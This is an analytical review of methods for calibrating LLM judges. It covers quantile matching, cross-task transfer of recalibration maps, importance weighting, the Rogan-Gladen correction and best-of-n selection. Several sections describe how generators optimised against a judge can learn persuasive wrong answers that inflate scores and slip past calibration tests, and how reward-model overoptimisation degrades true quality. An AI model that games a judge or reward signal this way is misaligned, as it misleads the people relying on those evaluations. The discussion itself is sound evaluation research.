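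Subasic and colleagues favour quantile matching, which gives the judge's top tenth of answers the ratings that humans gave to their own top tenth, and so on down the scale. It lowered the judge's absolute error by 31% and brought the distribution of its scores 28% closer to the human one. The closer distribution is weak evidence that individual scores are right, because quantile matching would reproduce the human distribution even for a judge that scored at random. The comparison between methods also appears to use each method's best checkpoint on the test data. That favours methods that update after every label, such as quantile matching, over methods that are fitted only once.

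For the methods with a single fit, ten times as many labels reduced the error by only 4.3%. Every method performed poorly on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own scoring rubric. A score of 4 may mean something different under each rubric, and a single map has to average over all of them.

Flexible corrections need more labels before they outperform simple ones. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a straight-line correction with a neural network that can learn any smooth curve. With 100 labels the two had about the same absolute error, and the straight line matched the distribution of reference scores better. With 1,500 labels the network's absolute error was 0.320 and the straight line's was 0.359. Morandi simulated the judge with a distortion that no straight line can fit, so the network was bound to do better with enough labels, but 100 weren't enough.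 Morandi also states two assumptions that most such comparisons leave implicit: the labelled examples come from the same distribution as later cases, and neither the judge nor the human raters drift.

The same trade-off appears with several judges. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared simple weighted combinations of up to seven judges with a table that stores a separate estimate for every pattern of verdicts. Seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 patterns, many of which may have few labels or none. The simpler combinations had lower squared error in 16 of 20 tests, although the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 11. In simulated data where the label depended on how six judges' verdicts interacted, the table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the labels covered every pattern.

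### An implausibly good result for judge panels

Li compared the standard maps on larger panels of 38 to 174 judges that choose the better of two responses. Li combined each panel's verdicts into one probability, then fitted a map on half of the pairs and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. The table gives the reported log loss.

| Map | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | LLMBar |
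|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.219 | 0.411 | 0.560 | 0.777 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.545 | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.378 |
| Platt scaling | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.777 |
| Beta calibration, with penalty | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Li recommends beta calibration with a penalty and sets the isotonic results aside as overfitting, because a panel produces few distinct scores and the isotonic map can memorise them. But overfitting should increase the loss on held-out pairs, and isotonic regression has the lowest loss possible there, given that Li keeps all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999.

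A more likely explanation is that nearly all the labels are the same. Li shuffles the order of the two responses but records whether each verdict was correct. If the label to be predicted is also stored as "correct", it never varies, and a map can return a constant close to 1 regardless of the judges' scores. That would explain why the isotonic map sends all scores to a single value. It would also explain why beta calibration raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 74.1% to 99.9%, even though a function of one score can normally do little to improve accuracy beyond moving the cutoff.

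If this inference is right, the table measures how quickly each map approaches a constant and doesn't help in choosing a map for a judge whose labels vary. The same doubt applies to Li's finding that maps transfer better from hard pairs to easy ones than from easy pairs to hard ones.

### Fitting on one task and applying the map to another

Afrin and Shihab ran the most thorough test of transfer between tasks. They took 40 items from each of eight tasks: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes-or-no question, dialogue summaries, Python programming and questions that invite common misconceptions. A small generator, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, answered each item once. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the generator's answer, and wrote a correctness score from 0 to 1.

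For each ordered pair of tasks, they fitted a map on 24 labelled answers from the source task and tested it on 24 answers from the target task. They fitted rival maps on a small labelled sample, the target task's other 16 answers. Eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each tested on 56 ordered pairs, give 448 primary transfers. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters add 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56. Repeating the primary transfers with answers from a second generator, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, brings the total to 1,176.

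The table shows the average change in Brier score for the eight primary judges, and the share of transfers in which the map made the score worse than the raw judge's.

| Map and labels | Change, first generator | Harm | Change, second generator | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, source task | −0.147 | 13% | −0.143 | 8% |
| Temperature, all tasks except the target | −0.163 | 17% | −0.152 | 9% |
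| Platt, source task | −0.052 | 34% | −0.058 | 24% |
| Beta, source task | −0.046 | 34% | −0.051 | 25% |
| Isotonic, source task | −0.078 | 33% | −0.113 | 22% |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% | −0.155 | 5% |
| Platt, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% | −0.102 | 11% |

Temperature scaling fitted on the source task clearly helps, with a 95% interval from −0.231 to −0.081. The interval for source-fitted Platt scaling on the first generator just includes zero. Fitting on 16 labels from the target task worked slightly better than fitting on 24 from another task, and temperature scaling on target labels stayed the best or joint best method over ten random splits. Its advantage in harm is less certain, because the intervals around 9% and 13% overlap almost completely.

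These gains look less impressive next to a judge that always answers 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. The raw judges averaged 0.414. Temperature scaling brought this to 0.267 with source labels and 0.243 with target labels, so even the best map was barely better than the constant. The judges' average AUROC was only 0.61, which limited how much any map could improve the score. Part of the weakness may come from the prompt, which cut each answer off after 300 characters. A worked mathematics solution is often longer than that, so the final number may have been cut off.

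Most of the improvement therefore probably came from removing overconfidence. When the raw scores are this bad, moving every score towards 0.5 is safe on almost any task. Platt scaling also fits the source task's rate of correct answers and applies it to the target. Suppose 90% of source answers are correct and the judge's scores are uninformative. The fitted slope is then zero, and every answer gets a score of 0.9. If only 20% of target answers are correct, the Brier score is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65. The slope was almost zero in a fifth of the source-task Platt fits.

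This also helps explain why transferred Platt maps did worse on stronger judges. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a Brier score of 0.299 before recalibration. Transferred maps raised it by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of cases, while maps fitted on 16 target labels lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a score of 0.232 before recalibration. Transferred maps raised it by 0.052, while maps fitted on target labels lowered it by the same amount and did no harm in any transfer. A better judge has less overconfidence to remove, so a borrowed accuracy rate is more likely to do more harm than good. The trend is only suggestive, though, because the comparison includes just one frontier judge.

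The difference in accuracy between the two tasks was a poor predictor of harm from a transferred map, and theory already rules it out as a reliable test. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and fell to 0.09 for the second generator. Afrin and Shihab also computed the correlation with labels shared between the predictor and the outcome, which inflated it to 0.44. The raw judge's Brier score on the 16 target labels was a better predictor of how well a transferred map would do for both generators.

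### Why reweighting changed nothing

Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, had no effect on these tasks. With or without the weights, Platt scaling had a mean Brier score of 0.362 and was harmful in 34% of transfers.

To find out whether the method or its assumptions caused the failure, Afrin and Shihab simulated four kinds of shift using real judge scores. Wherever a correction existed, they knew the correct weights or class proportions, so they could compare an estimated correction with the true one. The table gives mean Brier scores on the simulated target.

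| Simulated shift | Plain Platt | Estimated correction | True correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change in scores, with a pattern Platt can't fit | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild change in scores | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Fewer correct outputs | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Relation between score and correctness reversed | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

In the first simulation, low-scoring outputs were correct 75% of the time and high-scoring ones 25% of the time. The source had mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. Afrin and Shihab don't allow Platt scaling a negative slope, so it couldn't represent this falling curve and could at best fit the range of scores that mattered most. Weighting moved the fit to the target's range and recovered all of the available gain. In the mild case, an unweighted fit was already good enough. In the last case, the source labels were misleading about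 the target at every score, which no weights could fix.

The third simulation changes the share of correct outputs while keeping the mix within the correct and the incorrect groups fixed. The correction for this shift estimates the new share from unlabelled scores. It worked in the simulation, but on the real tasks it raised the Brier score by 0.023 and did harm in 49% of transfers. Changing the task evidently changes more than the share of correct outputs.

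On the real tasks, the weights came from a classifier trained to distinguish source questions from target questions by their words. It usually separated them perfectly, because mathematics problems and programming exercises use very different words. No source question then resembled the target questions, so all of them got similarly tiny ratios, and rescaling these to average 1 made every weight close to 1. The 24 labels kept an effective sample size of 23.9, and the weighted fit was almost identical to the unweighted one.

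The large effective sample size came from a complete lack of overlap here, although a large value usually suggests that weighting is safe. Afrin and Shihab conclude only that overlap failed for this representation of the text, and another might do better. The simulations don't settle whether another would, because they shift only a single number, the score. Weights based on the question would stay the same if the generator learned to write persuasive errors in its answers to the same questions.

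### A failure certificate with little power

Afrin and Shihab also propose a failure certificate, a statistical test that rejects a transferred map when its calibration error on the target task must exceed a chosen tolerance. It uses labelled samples from both tasks. Let A be the accuracy and M the average corrected score, with subscripts s for the source and t for the target. The test computes

L = |A_t − A_s| − |M_t − M_s| − |A_s − M_s| − 4ε_s − 2ε_t

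and rejects the map if L is above the tolerance. The first three terms measure how much of the change in accuracy the map failed to follow. The last two allow for sampling error, with

ε = √(ln(4(K + 1)/δ) / (2n)),

where K is the number of maps under test, δ the permitted chance of a false claim and n the number of labels from that task.

The allowance is too large for the test to work with small samples. With K = 6, δ = 0.05 and 16 labels from each task, ε is 0.44 and the allowance, which is the sum of the last two terms, is 2.67. A difference in accuracy can't exceed 1, so no data could lead to a rejection, and the certificate rejected nothing in the real audits. With 1,024 labels from each task, the allowance is still 0.33, so the first three terms must total at least 0.43 to establish a calibration error above 0.10.

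In simulated populations where the true error was known, nearly every map exceeded the 0.10 tolerance. The certificate rejected none of them with 256 labels, 2% with 512 and 13% with 1,024. Its bound was never above the true error, so the bound is valid, but a map that passes may still be badly wrong.

Some of this weakness comes from the certificate's design. The certificate builds on the earlier lower bound on calibration error, |A_t − M_t|, which depends only on the target task. Bounding that difference directly with the same kind of inequality gives an allowance of about 0.10 with 1,024 target labels, a third of the certificate's allowance. This test would still need hundreds of labels. Afrin and Shihab themselves recommend using a small label budget to fit a temperature on the target task.

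### Noise, labels and a stationary generator

Each task has only 40 items, so the results of individual transfers are noisy. If the score for one answer goes from perfect to completely wrong, the Brier score on 24 test answers changes by 0.04, nearly as much as the average effect of source-fitted Platt scaling. Some of the recorded harm and benefit is therefore due to chance. The 448 primary transfers also reuse the same eight judges and eight tasks, so they provide far less evidence than 448 independent transfers would. Afrin and Shihab allow for this by resampling whole judges and tasks, which is why their intervals are wide.

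The labels are also imperfect. For summaries and for questions about misconceptions, the label depends on word overlap with a reference, and a small language model decides the borderline cases, which include 65% of the summaries. A strict overlap rule agreed with the final summary labels only 32.5% of the time. With both tasks excluded, the correlation between the accuracy difference and the effect of Platt scaling was still weak, at 0.29. Two of the judges also failed to write a usable number in up to 21% of cases, which were scored 0.5. Excluding those cases barely changed the results.

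Both generators are very small, and nothing pushed either one toward answers the judge would score highly. Including the second one doesn't test a change of generator either, because every map was fitted and tested on answers from the same model.

The harm rates are therefore a baseline only for ordinary shift. Sixteen target labels were enough to fit a useful temperature partly because the target answers stayed the same after labelling, whereas a generator in training would keep changing them.

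## Experiments that change the policy being judged

Afrin and Shihab changed the questions and kept the generator fixed. Other experiments give the same prompts to several generators (called policies in this literature). Most of them use the judge to estimate a generator's average quality, because developers need that estimate to choose which of two models to release.

### Correcting an average

A developer wants E₁[Y], the average label of a new generator's answers, but has judge scores for every answer and labels for few or none. Averaging the corrected scores gives an estimate whose error is exactly

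E₁[Y] − E₁[g(S)] = E₁[Y − g(S)].

The difference Y − g(S) is the answer's signed residual. The estimate is right whenever these residuals average zero.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Five generators answered every prompt:

- The base generator was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.
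- The clone was the same model with a different random seed.
- The premium generator was the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.
- The prompt-engineered generator was the base model with a different system prompt.
- The unhelpful generator wrote deliberately confusing, low-quality answers.

The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the labels were GPT-5 grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The labels cost about 16 times as much as the judge's scores. Landesberg and Narayan fitted an isotonic map on a labelled share of the base generator's answers. An optional version first uses a smooth function to combine the score and the answer's length into one index, then runs isotonic regression on the ranks of that index. Two answers with the same score but different lengths can therefore get different corrected values, which helps if the judge overrates long answers.

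The map held for the clone, premium and prompt-engineered generators, whose mean residuals were consistent with zero. It overrated the unhelpful generator by 0.31.

### Ranking accuracy and interval coverage

Landesberg and Narayan repeated the estimates with 500 to 5,000 prompts, different shares of labels and 50 random seeds. The table gives averages over all these settings. Ranking accuracy is the share of the ten pairs of generators that the estimate orders correctly. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, excluding the unhelpful generator.

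| Estimate | Ranking accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw score | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Average corrected score, isotonic map | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Average corrected score, isotonic map with length | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Reweighted answers from the base generator | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Reweighted answers, smoothed weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |

Correcting the score alone barely improved the ranking, and most of the gain came from adding length. The unhelpful generator appears in four of the ten pairs, which makes ranking look easier than it is. If every method that averages scores ordered those four correctly, the best of them ordered 91% of the other six correctly and the raw judge 85%.

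Ranking accuracy reached 99% when all the prompts were used and 5% of them had labels. The 50 runs in that setting share the same prompts and answers and differ mainly in which answers are labeled, so they are much weaker evidence than 50 separate comparisons.

The last two rows of the table give results for importance weighting, which reuses the base generator's answers instead of generating new ones. For the clone, all the weights should be 1, but noise in the reported probabilities cut the effective sample size to 26% of the answers. For the other three generators, it was below 1%. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%, but the ranking stayed close to chance. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to the base generator seldom writing the kind of answer typical of the others. As in Afrin and Shihab's tests, a large effective sample size did not mean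 that reweighting had worked.

Nearly equal weights give every generator an estimate close to the base generator's own average. The typical error of these estimates was only 0.025, about the same as the map's, so the four ordinary generators were probably close in quality. The low error of the corrected averages is therefore only modest evidence that the map transfers.

The intervals around the estimates improved more clearly. Nominal 95% intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value. Intervals that treated the fitted map as exact contained it 15% to 52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan then refitted the map on each of 2,000 resamples of the data and added the mean residual of the labelled answers as a correction, which raised coverage to between 93% and 99%. Their coverage figures also leave out the unhelpful generator, so they apply to cases where the map transfers.

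### The mean-residual test

Landesberg and Narayan test whether a map transfers by labeling a sample of the new generator's answers and checking whether the mean residual is zero. The developer keeps the map if the test passes, and otherwise refits it on the new generator's labels or declines to report an absolute quality. Unlike multicalibration, the test needs no list of features chosen in advance.

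They recommend using 50 to 200 labels to test each generator. They report a 14-fold saving, because evaluating all five generators costs $4.05, compared with $55 to label every answer with GPT-5. That excludes testing the four new generators, which would take 200 to 800 more labels and reduce the saving to between 12-fold and 9-fold.

The smallest error the test can detect depends on the spread of the residuals. Suppose the labels are binary (right or wrong) and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4. At the usual 5% significance level, 50 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a mean residual of 0.16, and 200 labels give the same chance of detecting 0.08. Detecting 0.01 would take about 12,500 labels. An error of 0.31 would need only about 13, so the unhelpful generator hardly tests the method's sensitivity. Passing with 50 labels is weak evidence of transfer. A confidence interval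 for the mean residual is more informative than a pass because it shows how large the error could still be.

The mean residual can be zero even when individual scores are wrong, because the errors can cancel. Suppose half of a generator's answers have a corrected score of 0.9, the other half have 0.3, and 60% of each half are correct. The average corrected score and the accuracy are both 0.6, so the test should pass. But a user who accepts only the answers scored 0.9 would expect 10% of them to be wrong, when 40% are.

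Even errors in one direction can be hard to detect from the overall mean residual. In the earlier score band, the spread of persuasive errors lowered the share of correct outputs from 0.87 to 0.31. If that band holds a tenth of the generator's outputs and the map is accurate elsewhere, the mean residual is only −0.056, which a test with 200 labels would detect about half the time. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals in each of ten score bins. About 20 of the 200 labels would fall in the band, with a mean residual near −0.56, which is easy to detect. Detecting smaller errors within a bin would still take many more labels.

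### A prompted failure and a model's labels

The unhelpful generator was not optimised to score well, and the judge gave it lower scores. Landesberg and Narayan report its "corrected value" as about 0.48, well below the others at roughly 0.75. This figure is probably the map's own estimate, before the subtraction of 0.31, which would put the true average at about 0.17. If 0.31 had already been subtracted, the map's estimate would have been 0.79. That would rank the generator first and make at least four of the ten pairs wrong, which the reported ranking accuracy rules out.

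On that reading, the judge scored these answers lower, but not low enough. The base generator probably wrote few such answers, so there were few labels for fitting the map at the bottom of the scale. A generator trained against the judge would instead shift towards the top of the scale, but this experiment does not include one.

A less contrived failure appeared in a separate test on Python programming problems, where unit tests supplied the labels. When GPT-4o mini judged its own programs, the mean residual was −0.065, so the corrected scores were too high on average. This generator had no instructions to deceive the judge or write bad answers, but a model may favour its own style, and training against a judge could teach another model that style.

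The main experiment uses GPT-5's grade as "true quality". The judge and the labelling model come from the same company and may share preferences. If both models score a polished wrong answer too highly, its residual is close to zero and the test can't detect it. Landesberg and Narayan treat the choice of labels as outside their method and expect human ratings or business outcomes to replace GPT-5's grades in practice. The result therefore shows that a cheap model's scores can track an expensive model's grades across mild changes of generator, but not that they track human judgement.

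### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A correction designed for medical screening starts from the judge's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If θ is the generator's true accuracy, the judge accepts a share

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

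θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply this estimator to language-model judges and add confidence intervals that allow for error in the estimated rates. They claim the estimator stays unbiased when the new answers are more or less accurate than the calibration answers, provided the judge still accepts the same share of correct answers and the same share of wrong ones.

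When the judge's error rates stay the same, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has an advantage over a recalibration map. Suppose a judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, and is calibrated on a generator that is right half the time. It accepts 55% of the answers, and a map fitted to this data assigns a probability of being correct of 0.82 to accepted answers and 0.11 to rejected ones. If the generator's accuracy then falls to 0.2, the judge accepts 34% of the answers. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of accuracy is (0.34 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.2, which is right, while the map's average is 0.35.

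Most of the evidence for the claim comes from tests in which the judge's error rates within each label stay fixed. Lee and colleagues fixed them in a simulation and varied only the accuracy of the calibration answers. Landesberg and Narayan used real verdicts on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers and varied the share of calibration pairs in which the first answer won, but choosing pairs by their labels doesn't change how often the judge errs within each label. The Rogan-Gladen estimate's bias stayed below 0.007, while the bias of Landesberg and Narayan's own method ranged from −0.14 to +0.14. Their method was more accurate when the calibration share matched the share in the evaluated pairs, partly because it uses the full score and not just a yes-or-no verdict.

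Lee and colleagues also estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Their 95% intervals covered the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. They calibrated on a random tenth of each model's own comparisons, so this experiment doesn't test transfer from one generator to another.

### When wrong answers become more persuasive

Specificity is an average over the wrong answers that a particular generator writes. If the generator replaces clumsy errors with persuasive ones, specificity falls, even though the judge treats any given answer the same as before.

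Suppose the correction still assumes sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, but the new generator's errors have lowered the specificity to 0.4. Its true accuracy is 0.5. The judge accepts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 of the answers, and the correction gives

(0.75 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.55/0.7 = 0.79.

The raw score is too high by 0.25, and the corrected one is too high by 0.29. A generator with a true accuracy of 0.79 and the original kind of errors would produce the same raw score of 0.75, so no number of unlabelled verdicts can distinguish the two generators.

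Checking the judge's acceptance rate against the assumed rates catches extreme cases and needs no further data. If the assumed rates are right, the judge should accept between 20% and 90% of the answers, apart from sampling error. Wang's trained generator would have failed such a check. If its judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training, the level at which Wang set the threshold, the overall acceptance rate implies that it accepted about 46% of the wrong ones. With those rates, correcting the 91% acceptance after training gives an accuracy of 1.32, which is impossible. The check would not flag the worked example, because 0.75 is well inside the permitted range.

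Lee and colleagues propose a version of the correction for judges whose errors depend on a known feature such as length. They estimate the error rates separately for short and long answers, correct each group and average the results. This works if the rates stay fixed within each group, so it would miss persuasive wrong answers that are about as long as other answers.

### Sharing one calibration set between two models

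*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives evidence that the condition can fail without any optimisation. Sharing calibration data made the comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 worse on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, and the failure was larger on the benchmark's biology questions.

The labels came from an answer key. The correction estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and applied them to both models. But with Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity was 0.99 for Qwen and only 0.75 for Gemma. Specificity was low for both, at 0.40 for Qwen and 0.35 for Gemma. The table shows Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's.

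| Estimate | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction made it look far worse, with an interval that excludes zero. A second judge, Gemma 4, gave the same pattern. The paper derives the bias that borrowed error rates cause in the corrected accuracy:

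bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J.

Each change is the new generator's rate minus the borrowed one, and J is the borrowed sensitivity plus the borrowed specificity, minus 1. For Gemma, the formula gives about −0.46, which accounts for most of the actual error of −0.52. In the example with persuasive errors, it gives 0.5 × 0.4/0.7, which is the same 0.29 as before. A weak judge is especially risky because its J is small, so dividing by J turns a small change in its error rates into a large error in the estimate.

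This benchmark is a harsh test of the correction. The judge received each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and assessed whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the label depended only on whether the letter was right. A model that reaches the right letter through incomplete reasoning lowers the measured sensitivity even if the judge makes no mistake. The result is strong evidence against assuming shared error rates, but it doesn't show how much the rates usually differ.

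The paper recommends comparing J between the two models before sharing calibration data. The difference in J was clear in biology (−0.289, interval −0.456 to −0.125). In mathematics it was −0.119 and the interval just included zero, but the shared correction still showed a difference between two nearly equal models. Those estimates used about 430 labelled questions per model, so failing to detect a difference in error rates is not a good reason to assume the rates are the same.

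The prediction-powered estimate in the last row avoids the assumption by starting from the average label in a sample of each model's own answers. It adjusts that average based on how the judge's acceptance rate differs between the labelled sample and the other answers, and the adjustment shrinks when the judge is uninformative. This method did best overall, although its interval for biology did not contain the true difference.

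Once a developer has labels from the new generator, the judge may add little to an estimate of average quality. Lee and colleagues compare the Rogan-Gladen estimate with a plain average of the same number of human labels. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the Rogan-Gladen estimate to have lower variance, even with unlimited judged answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Labeling 200 answers every ten steps of a 150-step training run like Wang's would require 3,000 labels and still leave the steps between tests unchecked.

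## Best-of-n experiments: calibration among the top scores

A best-of-n system needs the judge to be right about the few drafts that score highest, rather than about the generator's average quality. This can go wrong, as it did in 2021 when Cobbe and colleagues' verifier chose worse answers from more than 400 drafts than from 400. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes the familiar overoptimisation curve, in which the judge's score keeps rising as optimisation gets stronger, while true quality first improves and then falls.

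Later work has shown that the curve isn't inevitable and has begun to explain when it appears. Wahi points out that the curve can't arise if the judge's score is always the true quality plus a constant, because the ranking is then perfect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four possible shapes: true quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

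### The expected quality of the winner

For a given problem, let u be a draft's position when all the drafts the generator might write are ranked by the judge's score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A draft at u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of the others. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of drafts at position u. If each draft is labeled either right or wrong, Q(u) is the share that are right. Assume that the drafts are independent and that no two have the same score.

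The position of a random draft is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n drafts lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the winner's position is the derivative, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging Q over this density gives the winner's expected quality:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The same formula holds for a whole set of problems if Q is averaged over them.

Suppose that, for every problem, a judge overrates the top 1% of drafts by 0.5 and is calibrated on the rest. Its expected calibration error is at most 0.005, which is low enough to pass almost any test. But with 64 drafts, the winner comes from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%, so its score is too high by 0.24 on average.

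Even a perfectly calibrated judge can make selection harmful. Developers usually fit a recalibration map on all problems together, whereas best-of-n compares only drafts of the same problem. Suppose a judge gives just two scores, a high one and a low one, and easy and hard problems are equally common:

| | Drafts with the high score | Correct, high score | Correct, low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 90% | 85% | 100% |
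| Hard problems | 10% | 10% | 25% |

Over all problems, 77.5% of the high-scoring drafts and 32.5% of the low-scoring ones are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated if its two scores are 0.775 and 0.325. But the score is informative only because it separates easy problems from hard ones. Among drafts for the same problem, the high-scoring ones are less likely to be correct, so choosing the highest-scoring of 32 drafts gives a correct answer 48% of the time, compared with 55% for a single draft.

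### When another draft makes things worse

Gui and colleagues use the formula to work out what one more draft adds. The new draft matters only if it beats the current winner, and then the expected quality changes by the difference in Q between the two positions. This gives

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the current winner lies below u and the new draft above it. This factor is never negative, so best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere. The factor is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of going from 99 drafts to 100 depends mostly on how Q changes near the 99th percentile.

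Gui and colleagues also prove that V has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V either does the same or falls from the start, so a developer can stop at the first n where another draft doesn't help. Khalaf and colleagues' stronger claim, that any bounded measure of quality has at most one turning point under best-of-n, can't be true in general. Suppose drafts that score below the median are wrong, those between the median and the 99th percentile are right, those between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles are wrong, and those above that are right. Accuracy then rises from 49% with one draft to 93% with 6, falls to about 6% with 500, and rises again to 99% with 50,000.

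### How the judge's errors set the limit

Whether Q falls at the top depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. Suppose a judge's score can be any real number, like a reward model's raw score, and equals the true quality (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) plus a random error that doesn't depend on quality. An output with score s is either correct, with an error of s − 1, or wrong, with an error of s. If half of all outputs are correct, the odds that this one is correct equal the probability density of an error of s − 1 divided by that of an error of s. The table gives the share of correct outputs at three scores.

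| Distribution of errors | Score 3 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 92% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 60% | 51% |

When errors are Gaussian, a large error is far less likely than a slightly smaller one, so very high scores come almost entirely from correct outputs. More drafts always help, though ever more slowly. Laplace errors become less frequent at a constant exponential rate, so the odds that a high-scoring output is correct stop improving and V levels off. Student's t has heavy tails, so an error of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99. An extreme score therefore carries almost no information about correctness, and the top-scoring draft ends up no better than a random one.

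With heavy tails, some finite n is therefore best, if selection helps at all. Gui and colleagues calculate that when half of the outputs are correct, the best n is 5, 11 and about 23 for Student's t with 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. These values were almost the same for the two sizes of error they tried.

Gaussian errors can also be harmful if their size varies with quality. Suppose correct outputs score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong outputs score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Half of all outputs are correct, as before. Among outputs that score 2, 67% are correct, but this falls to 14% at a score of 4 and under 2% at 5. Nearly all the highest scores belong to wrong outputs because their scores are more spread out. As n grows, best-of-n becomes almost certain to return a wrong output, even though correct outputs score higher on average. A judge that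 rejects most errors but greatly overrates a few would behave similarly.

### Simulated judges

Gui and colleagues checked the theory with up to 512 drafts in 162 simulated settings, which combined three distributions of true quality, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and quality. In the main 54 settings, true quality was spread evenly over a bounded range. Selection clearly got worse after a peak in 24 of these, exactly those with the four heaviest-tailed kinds of error. Error drawn from Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom produced no decline. The theory predicts one eventually, but 512 drafts were too few to reach it.

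Better judges delayed and reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best n from 12 to 32 and reduced the subsequent loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

In 12 further settings, the size of the errors depended on output quality. The selected output's quality was highest at 512 drafts in all six settings where better outputs had larger errors. It declined in four of the six where worse outputs had larger errors, and in at least one of those four the selected output was worse than a random one. One of the four judges ordered pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time, but going from the best n to 512 drafts still lowered quality by 0.60 standard deviations.

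These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they can't show which kinds of error real judges make.

### Real judges on mathematics and code

To test real judges, Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, as they normally would, none of the eight curves had a statistically supported decline.

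The only statistically supported decline in accuracy occurred when the judge Tulu 3 received the MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 0.06 lower at n = 256, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.09. The 1% of answers it scored highest were correct 3 percentage points less often than average, compared with 5 points more often than average when the questions were included.

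Removing the questions also moved the answer into the part of the chat meant for the user's message, so the missing questions may not have caused the decline. When Gui and colleagues kept the normal chat format and replaced each question with a placeholder, the decline shrank to 0.008 and its interval included zero. The unusual format therefore probably contributed, and the result is little evidence about judges in normal use.

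A broader test used PPE, a public benchmark for reward models, with 32 responses per prompt. It covered 13 reward models on five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. In 59 of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, the top-scoring eighth of responses was no worse than the average response. The six exceptions were all on programming:

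| Reward model | Pairs of programs ranked correctly | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 0.165 |
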